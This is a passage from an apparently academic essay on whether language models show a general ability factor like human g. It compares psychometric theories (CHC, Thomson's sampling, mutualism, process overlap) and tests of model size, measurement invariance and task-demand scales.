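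The mathematical labels have a different problem. The CHC model places quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning, and knowledge of mathematical procedures under quantitative knowledge. Ilić and Gignac sorted questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics subtest into both categories. In one question they chose for reasoning, a process removes contaminants from water at a rate proportional to the amount remaining. It removes 20% in the first minute, and the task is to find how long it takes to remove 98%.

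A question about exponential decay can test knowledge in one person and reasoning in another. Someone who has studied the topic will solve 0.8ᵗ = 0.02 and get about 18 minutes, while someone who hasn't must work out an approach. Which ability the question tests in a language model depends on the model's training data, which the developer has usually not published, so reading the question is not enough to classify it.

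Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, see a more general obstacle. Cognitive scientists start with abilities that people are known to have and try to explain what produces them. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which abilities a model has or how those abilities develop, so they cannot easily tell whether a test measures one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object to naming a new ability only after a larger model has displayed it, because a useful theory would predict which ability will appear and when.

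The 2024 study did not test spatial ability, memory span or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac suggest that a model's context window, the amount of text it can use at once, might serve as a rough measure of short-term memory. Gignac and Szodorai would like to see such a test because memory span is not obviously a form of achievement and because, in people, working memory shares about half its variance with fluid reasoning.

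A language model's context window is a design limit. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits, while the windows that Gignac and Szodorai listed in March 2024 ranged from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 to 200,000 for Claude 2.1. All of those models could hold far more than seven digits, so a standard digit-span test might hardly distinguish between them. How well a model uses the text in its window is probably closer to what psychologists mean by working memory.

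### Artificial achievement and the demand for novelty

Gignac and Szodorai propose a definition of artificial intelligence that researchers could turn into a test. It is the "maximal capacity" of an artificial system, working through algorithms, to complete "a novel standardized task with veridical scoring". Their definition of human intelligence is the same except that perceptual and cognitive processes replace the algorithms. The main terms are:

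- **Maximal capacity** is the best a person or system can do, not what it typically does.
- **Novel** means that the test taker has had no exposure to the task, and ideally does not even know what type of question to expect.
- **Standardized** means that every test taker gets the same instructions and procedures.
- **Veridical scoring** means that there are objective criteria for a correct answer, on which experts agree.

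Achievement is what someone has attained in a particular domain through instruction or practice. A bar exam measures achievement because candidates study for it. Expertise is exceptionally high performance after extensive practice.

The evidence for separating these from intelligence comes from studies of practice. In a 1982 study, two college students learned to repeat 68 and 82 digits from memory after about 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such gains are usually very specific. In a later study, practice with digits did not improve memory for letters. People who took the 36-question Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices three times answered about two more questions correctly each time, but other research attributes such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategies rather than better reasoning.

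Gignac and Szodorai argue that AI developers routinely break the rule that test problems should be new to the test taker. They cite a review which found that researchers train AI systems for Raven's-type puzzles on puzzles of the same type, and regard the 60 in the standard version as too few for this. They also discuss a 2004 program that could solve the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of blocks between pegs. Its programmers had supplied methods for organising and solving the problem, which people taking the test must devise themselves.

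These examples involve specialised systems, so they are weak evidence about language models. Gignac and Szodorai base their argument about these models mainly on the contamination of training data and on uneven performance. Some models could write a coherent story but were surprisingly poor at working out what a speaker implies. Gignac and Szodorai take this as a sign that the models acquired separate skills through specific training.

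Intelligence and achievement are not sharply distinct in people either. The CHC model of intelligence includes domain-specific knowledge and quantitative knowledge, which people acquire largely through study. Gignac and Szodorai suggest that the Woodcock–Johnson "tests of achievement" would be better described as an IQ test, because many people have not studied the content. By this reasoning, whether a test measures intelligence or achievement depends on whether the person taking it has studied the content.

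### Detterman's challenge to Watson

Detterman (2011) had already called for novel tests in *A challenge to Watson*, a challenge to AI researchers issued after Watson won *Jeopardy!*. The editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and members of a society for intelligence research would write new IQ tests, and in the harder version of the challenge, programmers could not adapt the computer to them. Detterman doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

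Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that a much simpler program had already done well on IQ tests. In 2003 an undergraduate wrote about 960 lines of code that could complete number series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and use a list of 25,143 words to find a prefix or suffix that fitted several words. For other kinds of question, the researchers credited the program with the score expected from guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

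The tests were new to the program, but the programmers knew that most IQ questions belonged to a small number of types. Keeping the questions secret, as Detterman proposed, is therefore not enough. This supports Gignac and Szodorai's stricter condition that the type of question should be unfamiliar too.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also warn against choosing tests just because machines fail them. Such a test would separate people from current machines without measuring intelligence, like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. It would also need replacing as machines improved.

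### New mathematics and the achievement argument

The positive manifold is evidence against the most extreme version of the achievement argument, in which each benchmark score reflects only its own training. If practice has only narrow effects, as it usually does in people, then training skills separately should not make the same models better at nearly everything. The correlations between benchmarks are still compatible with a milder version, in which developers who train on a broader and better mix of material could raise achievement in many subjects at once. Gignac and Szodorai suggest the name "artificial general achievement" for the result.

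A more direct reply is that language models have helped mathematicians prove results that nobody had proved before. No training data could have contained those proofs, so it is hard to describe the work as reproducing studied material. When a computer program can check every step, the scoring is also as objective as possible.

A strict reading of the novelty criterion might still exclude a language model's proof of a new theorem, but it would then also exclude an experienced mathematician's. The type of task is familiar to both, since the model has learned from many existing proofs and the mathematician has practiced for decades. The criterion would therefore no longer identify something that people have and machines lack. It would be more consistent to say that expertise and intelligence both contribute to such work, in people and in machines.

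Open problems are not standardised tests either. When a mathematician guides the model, it is hard to tell how much of the result to credit to the model.

New results of this kind weaken the general claim that language models show only achievement. They are much less relevant to artificial general ability (AGA), which Ilić and Gignac found among models that averaged 18% on primary-school word problems. One model's success on an open problem would not show why some models from early 2024 were better than others. Researchers could investigate that by giving a range of models new types of problem and checking whether the scores correlate with the general factor. The neuropsychological tests were a small step in this direction.

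### Measurement invariance

Even on a novel test, a person and a model with the same score may not have the same ability. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if test takers with equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever group they belong to. In the notation of factor analysis, with a constant added and random error left out:

score = t + Lf

Here f is the ability, t is the expected score of a test taker whose ability is 0, and L is the number of points the score rises per unit of ability. Invariance requires t and L to be the same in both groups.

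Suppose a test score equals t + L × ability, where L is 10 for both people and models, but t is 50 for people and 65 for models because the models have had more practice with that type of question. A person who scores 70 then has an ability of 2, and a model that scores 70 has an ability of 0.5. If L also differs between people and models, a 10-point gap between two models reflects a different gap in ability than a 10-point gap between two people.

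To check for invariance, researchers need many people and many models to take several tests of the same ability, so that they can estimate t and L separately for each group. Haznitrama and colleagues compared only about ten people and ten models, which is far too few, but they found that people and models made different kinds of errors. This is a reason to doubt that equal scores on their tests meant equal abilities.

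Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that factor loadings "cannot be extrapolated between dissimilar distributions" such as humans and machines. They point out that a short program can complete a series, a task with a high loading on g in people, while machines of the time could not read distorted text, which probably has a very low loading in people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that loadings require a population, and there is no agreed way to sample from the population of possible machines, which also changes quickly.

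Similar loadings would not prove invariance either, because two groups can have the same loading on a test and use quite different methods to solve it. A mathematical test had the highest loading on AGA, and Ilić and Gignac note that arithmetic is among the strongest indicators of g in several human studies. They suggest, plausibly, that models which are good at mathematics may be more precise, better at correcting errors over several steps and better at manipulating symbols, all of which would help with other tasks.

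Two models can also give the same correct answer using different abilities, as when one has memorised the question and the other has to work out the answer. Factor analyses of leaderboards assume that each test measures the same abilities in every model.

### Applying the CHC model to machines

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure AI against human abilities. It lists ten broad abilities based on the CHC model, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, speed and several kinds of memory. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% represents the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. GPT-5 did well on knowledge, reading and mathematics but scored almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

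This covers much more than the twelve tests of the 2024 study, and the separate scores expose a missing ability that an average over academic benchmarks would hide. The total is not evidence for or against AGA because it measures a level rather than a pattern of correlations. The equal weights are a choice, and other weights would give different totals. The method also depends on the human categories applying to machines. Those categories came from factor analysis of human scores, and in the 2024 data the tests assigned to one category often did not belong together.

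Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that applying the CHC model to language models is a category error. Reddy tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on four of the abilities and scored the answers in two ways. One method required an exact match with the expected answer. In the other, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. Reddy also converted the results to IQ scores:

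IQ = 100 + 15 × (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

Exact-match scores and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.175 over 1,800 answers. On knowledge questions, every model scored 100% by exact match but only 25 to 62% from the judge. Reddy calls this statistically impossible under valid measurement and treats it as proof that the human scheme does not fit.

An error in the scoring is a much simpler explanation. A response that exactly matches the expected answer should also satisfy a judge who looks for the right idea. Reddy's own example also contradicts the 100% figure. In it, a model asked for the capital of France replies with a full sentence about Paris and gets an exact-match score of 0. Within the other three abilities, the two methods correlated at 0.33 to 0.69, so the faulty knowledge scores probably account for much of the low overall figure.

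The IQ scores are no more dependable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 121, and GPT-5 had 100, although the judge rated GPT-5 higher on all four abilities. A different scoring formula gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 81.

Two of Reddy's points hold despite these problems. Exact-match scoring penalises a model for wordiness, which is unrelated to the ability being tested. And an IQ formula with human norms assumes measurement invariance, which Reddy's study did not test. But Reddy's claim that language models have perfect recall of the text in their input is too strong, since the models in Haznitrama and colleagues' study often failed to use earlier moves that were in their input.

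### Scales based on the demands of tasks

A different approach is to describe the questions before testing any models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published such a method in *Nature*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much a question demands of one dimension, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Each level comes with three example questions. The rubrics fall into three groups:

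- **Eleven cognitive dimensions**, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension, and understanding other minds.
- **Five areas of knowledge**, such as natural science, social science and everyday customs.
- **Two other sources of difficulty**. Atypicality is how unusual a question is, which helps to identify answers that a model may have memorised. Volume is the amount of work in a question.

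A separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

In one test question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The volume of work in a question also matters, because small chances of error add up. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even though ten additions need no more mathematical ability than one.

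Applying the rubrics would take people a long time, so GPT-4o does the rating. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that its 289,944 ratings of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks agreed well with human ratings. *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing smaller sets of benchmark questions, also uses GPT-4o to rate questions on 16 of the same dimensions, so it is not an independent check on the rater.

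The researchers measure a model's ability on each of 18 dimensions by plotting its success rate at each level of demand. The higher the demands at which the model still succeeds, the higher its ability level on that dimension. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

Researchers who use demand scales fix the meaning of each dimension in advance. As Zhou and colleagues emphasise, a model's results on these scales do not depend on which other models are tested. In a factor analysis, adding or removing models changes the factors, and researchers have to interpret each factor afterwards.

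The researchers tested 15 models from three families and reported several results:

- Many benchmarks did not measure what their designers intended. Some lacked questions at a full range of levels on the intended dimension, and many made demands on other dimensions too.
- Model size largely determined the levels for knowledge. Models that reason at length had higher levels for logical and quantitative reasoning, for learning and abstraction, and for understanding other minds.
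- The ratings helped predict whether a model would get an individual question right. They did better than methods based on the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

The second result is consistent with other evidence that model size affects factual recall more than it affects reasoning. It also suggests that models' scores have at least two sources, which a single general factor would combine.

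The successful predictions are good evidence that the ratings reflect real aspects of difficulty, but weaker evidence that models meet a question's demands the way people do. A rubric can show that a question requires logical reasoning from someone who does not know the answer, but a model may have seen the question in training or found a shortcut. The atypicality rating addresses this only indirectly, because it describes the question, not the model's training data.

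Zhou and colleagues also disagree with Gignac and Szodorai about which human abilities are worth measuring. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider not very informative about AI systems. The remaining abilities may suit machines better than the full CHC model does, but they give an incomplete comparison with people.

The 18 dimensions correlated only moderately, and the researchers take this as a sign that they may be distinct capabilities. However, these correlations are between the demands of different questions, whereas a general factor depends on correlations in the scores of different models. A question can require logic without requiring much knowledge, but the models best at logic could still be the ones that know the most.

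## What could make benchmark scores rise together

The models that are best at logic may also know the most facts, but the correlation does not show why. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century. Some think a single cause explains why people's test scores correlate. Others think that tests draw on overlapping sets of small elements, that abilities help one another to grow, or that a few general processes limit performance on most tests. Any of these four mechanisms can produce a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests correlate positively, and all four have counterparts in language models.

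### A single cause

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and Jensen linked it to the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) object that a century of research has produced no agreement on where g comes from. Psychologists who believe in a single cause still cannot explain how it works in the brain, how it develops or how it produces test scores.

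The counterpart in a language model would be one property that makes the model better or worse at everything. Krakauer suggests that a shared mechanism could come from the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and from the goal of predicting text. But a correlation across models requires something that varies between them, and these two are much the same in nearly all the models on a leaderboard. They therefore cannot explain why some models score higher than others.

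Models differ in how well they predict new text. Zhang and colleagues found that base models' rankings on this measure closely matched their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. However, predicting text well may depend on thousands of separate skills, so this agreement is not strong evidence that a single cause makes benchmark scores rise together.

### Thomson's sampling theory

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a single cause. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he imitated ten mental tests with dice. Each throw of 145 dice stood for one boy, and his score on each test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards two to five tests each, so no die affected more than half the tests.

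Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives an expected correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. After 36 throws, the scores passed the statistical check that Spearman used to identify a general factor. Thomson had chosen the overlaps deliberately, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability did not exist. The experiment showed only that scores could pass Spearman's check whether they came from a general factor or from overlapping components.

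In a later version of the theory, chance determines the overlaps. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, supposes that the mind has N small elements, which he calls bonds. One test uses a fraction p of them and another uses a fraction q. If each test draws its elements at random, the expected number in common is pqN. When the elements are independent and equally important, the correlation is the overlap divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

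correlation = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Suppose there are 100 elements and each test uses a random 73 of them. Any two tests would share about 53 elements, giving a correlation of 53/73, or about 0.73, which is the mean correlation in the 2024 study. Only about 2% of the elements (0.73¹²) would be used by all of twelve such tests.

Scores produced this way fit a one-factor model. Tests that use fractions p and q of the elements have loadings of √p and √q, and the product of the loadings is √(pq). In a one-factor model of four tests, A, B, C and D, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D equals the correlation of A with C times that of B with D. Thomson calculated that, with chance overlaps, the difference between these two products has a standard deviation of 0.20 with six elements and 0.13 with twelve. The standard deviation approaches zero as the number of elements increases.

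A good fit is therefore not evidence for a single cause rather than many elements. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares Thomson's theory with Spearman's, concludes that the two are "statistically indistinguishable" although they imply very different accounts of the brain.

In a language model, the elements could be the many facts, language patterns and procedures it learns in training. To answer a history question, a model might need to know the period, understand old-fashioned prose and rule out wrong options. A law question would use some of the same elements. Models would differ because they had learned different things from their training data.

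### Objections to the sampling theory

Spearman objected that a high correlation would mean each test used nearly the whole mind. By that reasoning, the three knowledge tests in the 2024 study, which correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, would each need about 98% of the elements. Thomson replied that similar tests may draw on the same smaller pool of elements, which is plausible for three sets of MMLU knowledge questions.

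Spearman also objected that people would hardly differ if their abilities were the sum of many independent elements. Suppose a test uses 10,000 elements and each model has a 50% chance of having learned any one of them. The share learned would vary across models with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Ilić and Gignac report an average standard deviation of 20 points in the models' test scores. Independent elements could produce such a wide spread only if they were few or if scores were extremely sensitive to small differences in how many a model had learned.

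Thomson answered that some people have many elements and others few, because of heredity, education or both. This is reasonable, but it means the elements are no longer independent, because something has given some people more of nearly all of them. In language models, that could be size or the amount of training data.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson merely renamed Spearman's loadings, because an element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability. The objection has more force when the correlations are high. A typical element would help with roughly half the tests at the human average of about 0.45 to 0.50, and with nearly three-quarters at 0.73. Tredoux adds that hard problems require steps in the right order, which a simple count of elements does not capture.

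According to van der Maas and colleagues, Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticized the sampling theory because some very similar tests correlate only modestly while some unrelated ones correlate strongly. Similarly, in the 2024 study, two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35, while the composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics correlated at 0.78 or more with the law, health and history tests. The sampling theory is consistent with these results only if the elements the questions share differ from those their subjects suggest.

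### Mutualism

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another develop. For example, a larger vocabulary helps people learn to reason, and better reasoning helps them work out what new words mean. Its equations come from ecology, where species can benefit from each other's growth.

In this theory, called mutualism, each ability grows towards its own limit, K, and gets a boost from the others. With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, and a boost of strength m, growth stops when:

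x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

If the limits are unrelated and vary equally, the two abilities will correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). A boost of m = 0.08 gives a correlation of only 0.16. With ten abilities that all help one another, the same boost gives 0.58, because each ability also helps the others indirectly by improving abilities that help them. The interactions can therefore be weak, and Kan and colleagues note that some pairs need not interact at all.

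*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports some evidence from 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism explained these changes better than a single general factor did.

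In a language model, the counterpart would be transfer between skills during training. A model that has learned to follow long passages may extract more facts from later ones, which may help it follow scientific arguments. To test for this, researchers could train some copies of a model on extra text about one subject and check whether they then learned other subjects faster than the remaining copies. This would be a better test than comparing saved copies from different stages of training, because nearly all scores rise during training anyway.

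Before his work on language models, Gignac argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable at age three. If abilities come to correlate by strengthening one another, the correlations should start low and grow. Van der Maas and Kan disputed this reasoning. The same test would be harder to interpret in language models, because most scores early in training are near the guessing level and would correlate weakly under any theory.

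### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway (2016) revised Thomson's idea in *Process Overlap Theory*. They agree that every test draws on many processes, but think a few general ones are involved far more often than the rest. These are mainly the executive processes of working memory, such as keeping attention on a goal and updating information.

The general processes act as a bottleneck. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a strength in one specific process can make up for a weakness in another in the same domain, such as language, but not for a weakness in a general process. For example, suppose someone has a 60% chance of keeping track of a problem and a 90% chance of knowing the necessary vocabulary. Their chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, and even a perfect vocabulary would raise it only to 60%.

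Kovacs and Conway see g as a result of this overlap, not a cause of test scores. In a 2019 article, they write that a general factor creates an "illusion of explanation", because its account is statistical rather than psychological.

Several things may limit a language model's performance, including how well it understands instructions, uses information from earlier in the input and gives answers in the required form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is evidence that the multiple-choice format is one of these limits.

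If bottlenecks cause the positive manifold, correlations should be highest among weak models and fall once most models have passed the bottlenecks. Ilić and Gignac cite a 1989 study that found a similar pattern in people, where correlations between tests were highest in groups with low IQs. In Krakauer's data, the correlations did fall as models improved, but that could also be because the later models' scores varied less.

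### Combinations and selection

These explanations are compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) combine mutualism with overlapping tests, and give some processes, such as working memory, more influence than others. Sarraf and colleagues propose that people have two kinds of g, one a common cause associated with fluid reasoning and the other a summary of many influences on acquired knowledge. Language models could have a similar mixture if reasoning tests depended on a few shared processes while knowledge tests depended on many separately stored facts.

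Selection can also create correlations. Thomson describes Bronson Price's 1936 argument that people often choose partners of similar overall merit, so their children tend to inherit different strengths from each parent. The traits then become correlated even if no process in the mind connects them. Developers may create similar correlations when they merge models that both have high average scores. Customers' demand for models that do everything well would encourage this, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

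### Size as a cause and size as a label

The claim that AGA reflects scale rather than cognition treats the two as alternatives. They may be a cause and its effect. The claim could mean any of three things:

- Size increases one real ability, which then raises all the scores.
- Size increases many separate skills, and the general factor only summarises them.
- The general factor is simply size under another name.

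Of the possible explanations, only model size would make artificial general ability (AGA) redundant, and it is the least plausible. Test scores still correlate substantially after researchers control for parameter count, and component scores predict performance on new tests better than parameter count does.

Ilić and Gignac's comparison of parameter count with neuron density is loose. They describe most parameters as weights on the connections between a network's nodes, so a parameter is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron. Parameter count is also a total rather than a density. Still, biologists do not treat neurons and cognition as competing explanations of what an animal can do, and there is no more reason to treat parameters and ability that way.

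Intelligence also correlates with brain size in human adults, at about 0.4 according to Tredoux, which corresponds to 16% of the variance. Few people would conclude that intelligence is merely brain size, and a higher correlation would not justify that conclusion either. The figure of 0.54 for language models is not directly comparable, because a wider range of sizes tends to raise a correlation. Adult brains seldom differ in size by even a factor of two, while the models in the 2024 study differed by a factor of several hundred or more.

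### The proportionality test

Researchers can test whether size acts only through one ability. If it does, then for each test:

correlation with size = loading × the factor's correlation with size

In the 2024 study, the factor correlated with model size at 0.54, and the tests' loadings on the factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. The test with the lowest loading should therefore correlate with size at about 0.35, and the test with the highest at about 0.52. If the factor measured only size, its correlation with size would be 1, and each test would correlate with size as strongly as with the factor.

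If size increases separate skills by different amounts, tests' loadings on the general factor should not be proportional to their correlations with size. Factual recall, for example, might depend heavily on how much a model can store, and logic much less. A test of obscure facts could then have a modest loading but a very high correlation with size.

Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose Thomson's theory is right and greater size raises a model's chance of learning each element by the same amount. Benchmarks that use more elements will then have higher loadings and proportionally higher correlations with size, just as they would if there were a single ability. Psychologists have met a similar problem with heritability, which tends to be higher for tests with higher loadings on g. Van der Maas and colleagues report that Kan reproduced this pattern in simulations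 of their network model, which has no single cause.

The published results suggest that size does not act only through one ability. If it did, the group factor in a bifactor model would be unrelated to size. But Ilić and Gignac's group factor for knowledge and reading correlated with parameter count at 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18), and fitting a curve accounted for a further 23% of the variance. The group factor rose mainly among the smaller models, so part of this relationship may come from the size at which models learn to handle MMLU's format.

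Three other results are consistent with model size having a separate effect on knowledge or on particular tests. Factual recall follows size more closely than GPQA Diamond scores do, the MMLU-Pro group factor rises with size, and Kearns's model fitted slightly worse when size could affect the subtasks only through five factors. None of these results cleanly tests proportionality with a single general factor.

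A clean analysis would use the same models to estimate each test's loading and its correlation with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac have published their data, so anyone could calculate these for the twelve tests. Random error in the scores would not be a serious problem, because it lowers a test's loading and its correlation with size by the same proportion. Related models would be a bigger problem, because they provide less information than independent ones. A correlation of 0.44 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 577 independent models, but it would be about 0.08 if the 577 provided only as much information as 100 independent models.

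The best data would come from several developers who each trained models of different sizes on the same text. Ilić and Gignac cite a study that came close to this for one developer, comparing four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, from 3.86 billion to 16.1 billion parameters, on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, but not linearly on every test. Experiments like this can show that size is a cause of higher scores. Determining whether size affects one ability or many separate skills requires many model families, because almost all scores rise together within a single family.

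### Differences between models and processes inside one

Even a perfect test of proportionality would measure only differences between models, not what happens inside any of them. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess. The amount of practice may explain why some people play better than others, but it explains almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, a general factor in people's test scores doesn't imply that the brain has a module for general intelligence.

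A correlation between benchmark scores across models does not show whether the tasks use the same parts within each model. Every model could have completely separate parts for mathematics and history, with some developers training all the parts better than others do. The scores would then correlate strongly even though no part was involved in both subjects. Alternatively, every model could use the same part for all tasks, and that part could work equally well in all of them. Removing it would ruin every score, but it would contribute nothing to the general factor because it would not differ between models.

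To learn about processes inside a model, researchers have to change something, such as how long the model reasons, and measure the effect on several tests. In experiments by Patel and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, longer reasoning raised the same model's scores on several kinds of reasoning problem but hardly at all on factual recall. This suggests that reasoning tasks share some process that recalling facts does not need.

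Interpretability research, which investigates what the parts of a model do, offers a more precise method called ablation. Researchers switch off one part and see which abilities suffer. Jensen and Eysenck used similar evidence against Thomson when they pointed out that brain damage sometimes impairs a very specific ability. With a language model, researchers can choose the part, repeat the experiment and also try strengthening it through training. The four theories lead to different expectations:

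| Explanation | What differs between models | Likely effect of strengthening one part |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One property that affects all tests | All scores rise in line with their loadings, if the part is the common cause |
| Sampling | The small elements each model has learned | Scores rise slightly on the tests that use the part |
| Mutualism | How far each skill can grow by itself | One skill improves first, and others then improve faster in later training |
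| Process overlap | The quality of a few general processes | Many scores rise if the part was a bottleneck, and few if it was not |

To connect such a part to AGA, researchers would also have to show that it works better in some models than in others and that these differences account for the correlations between tests.
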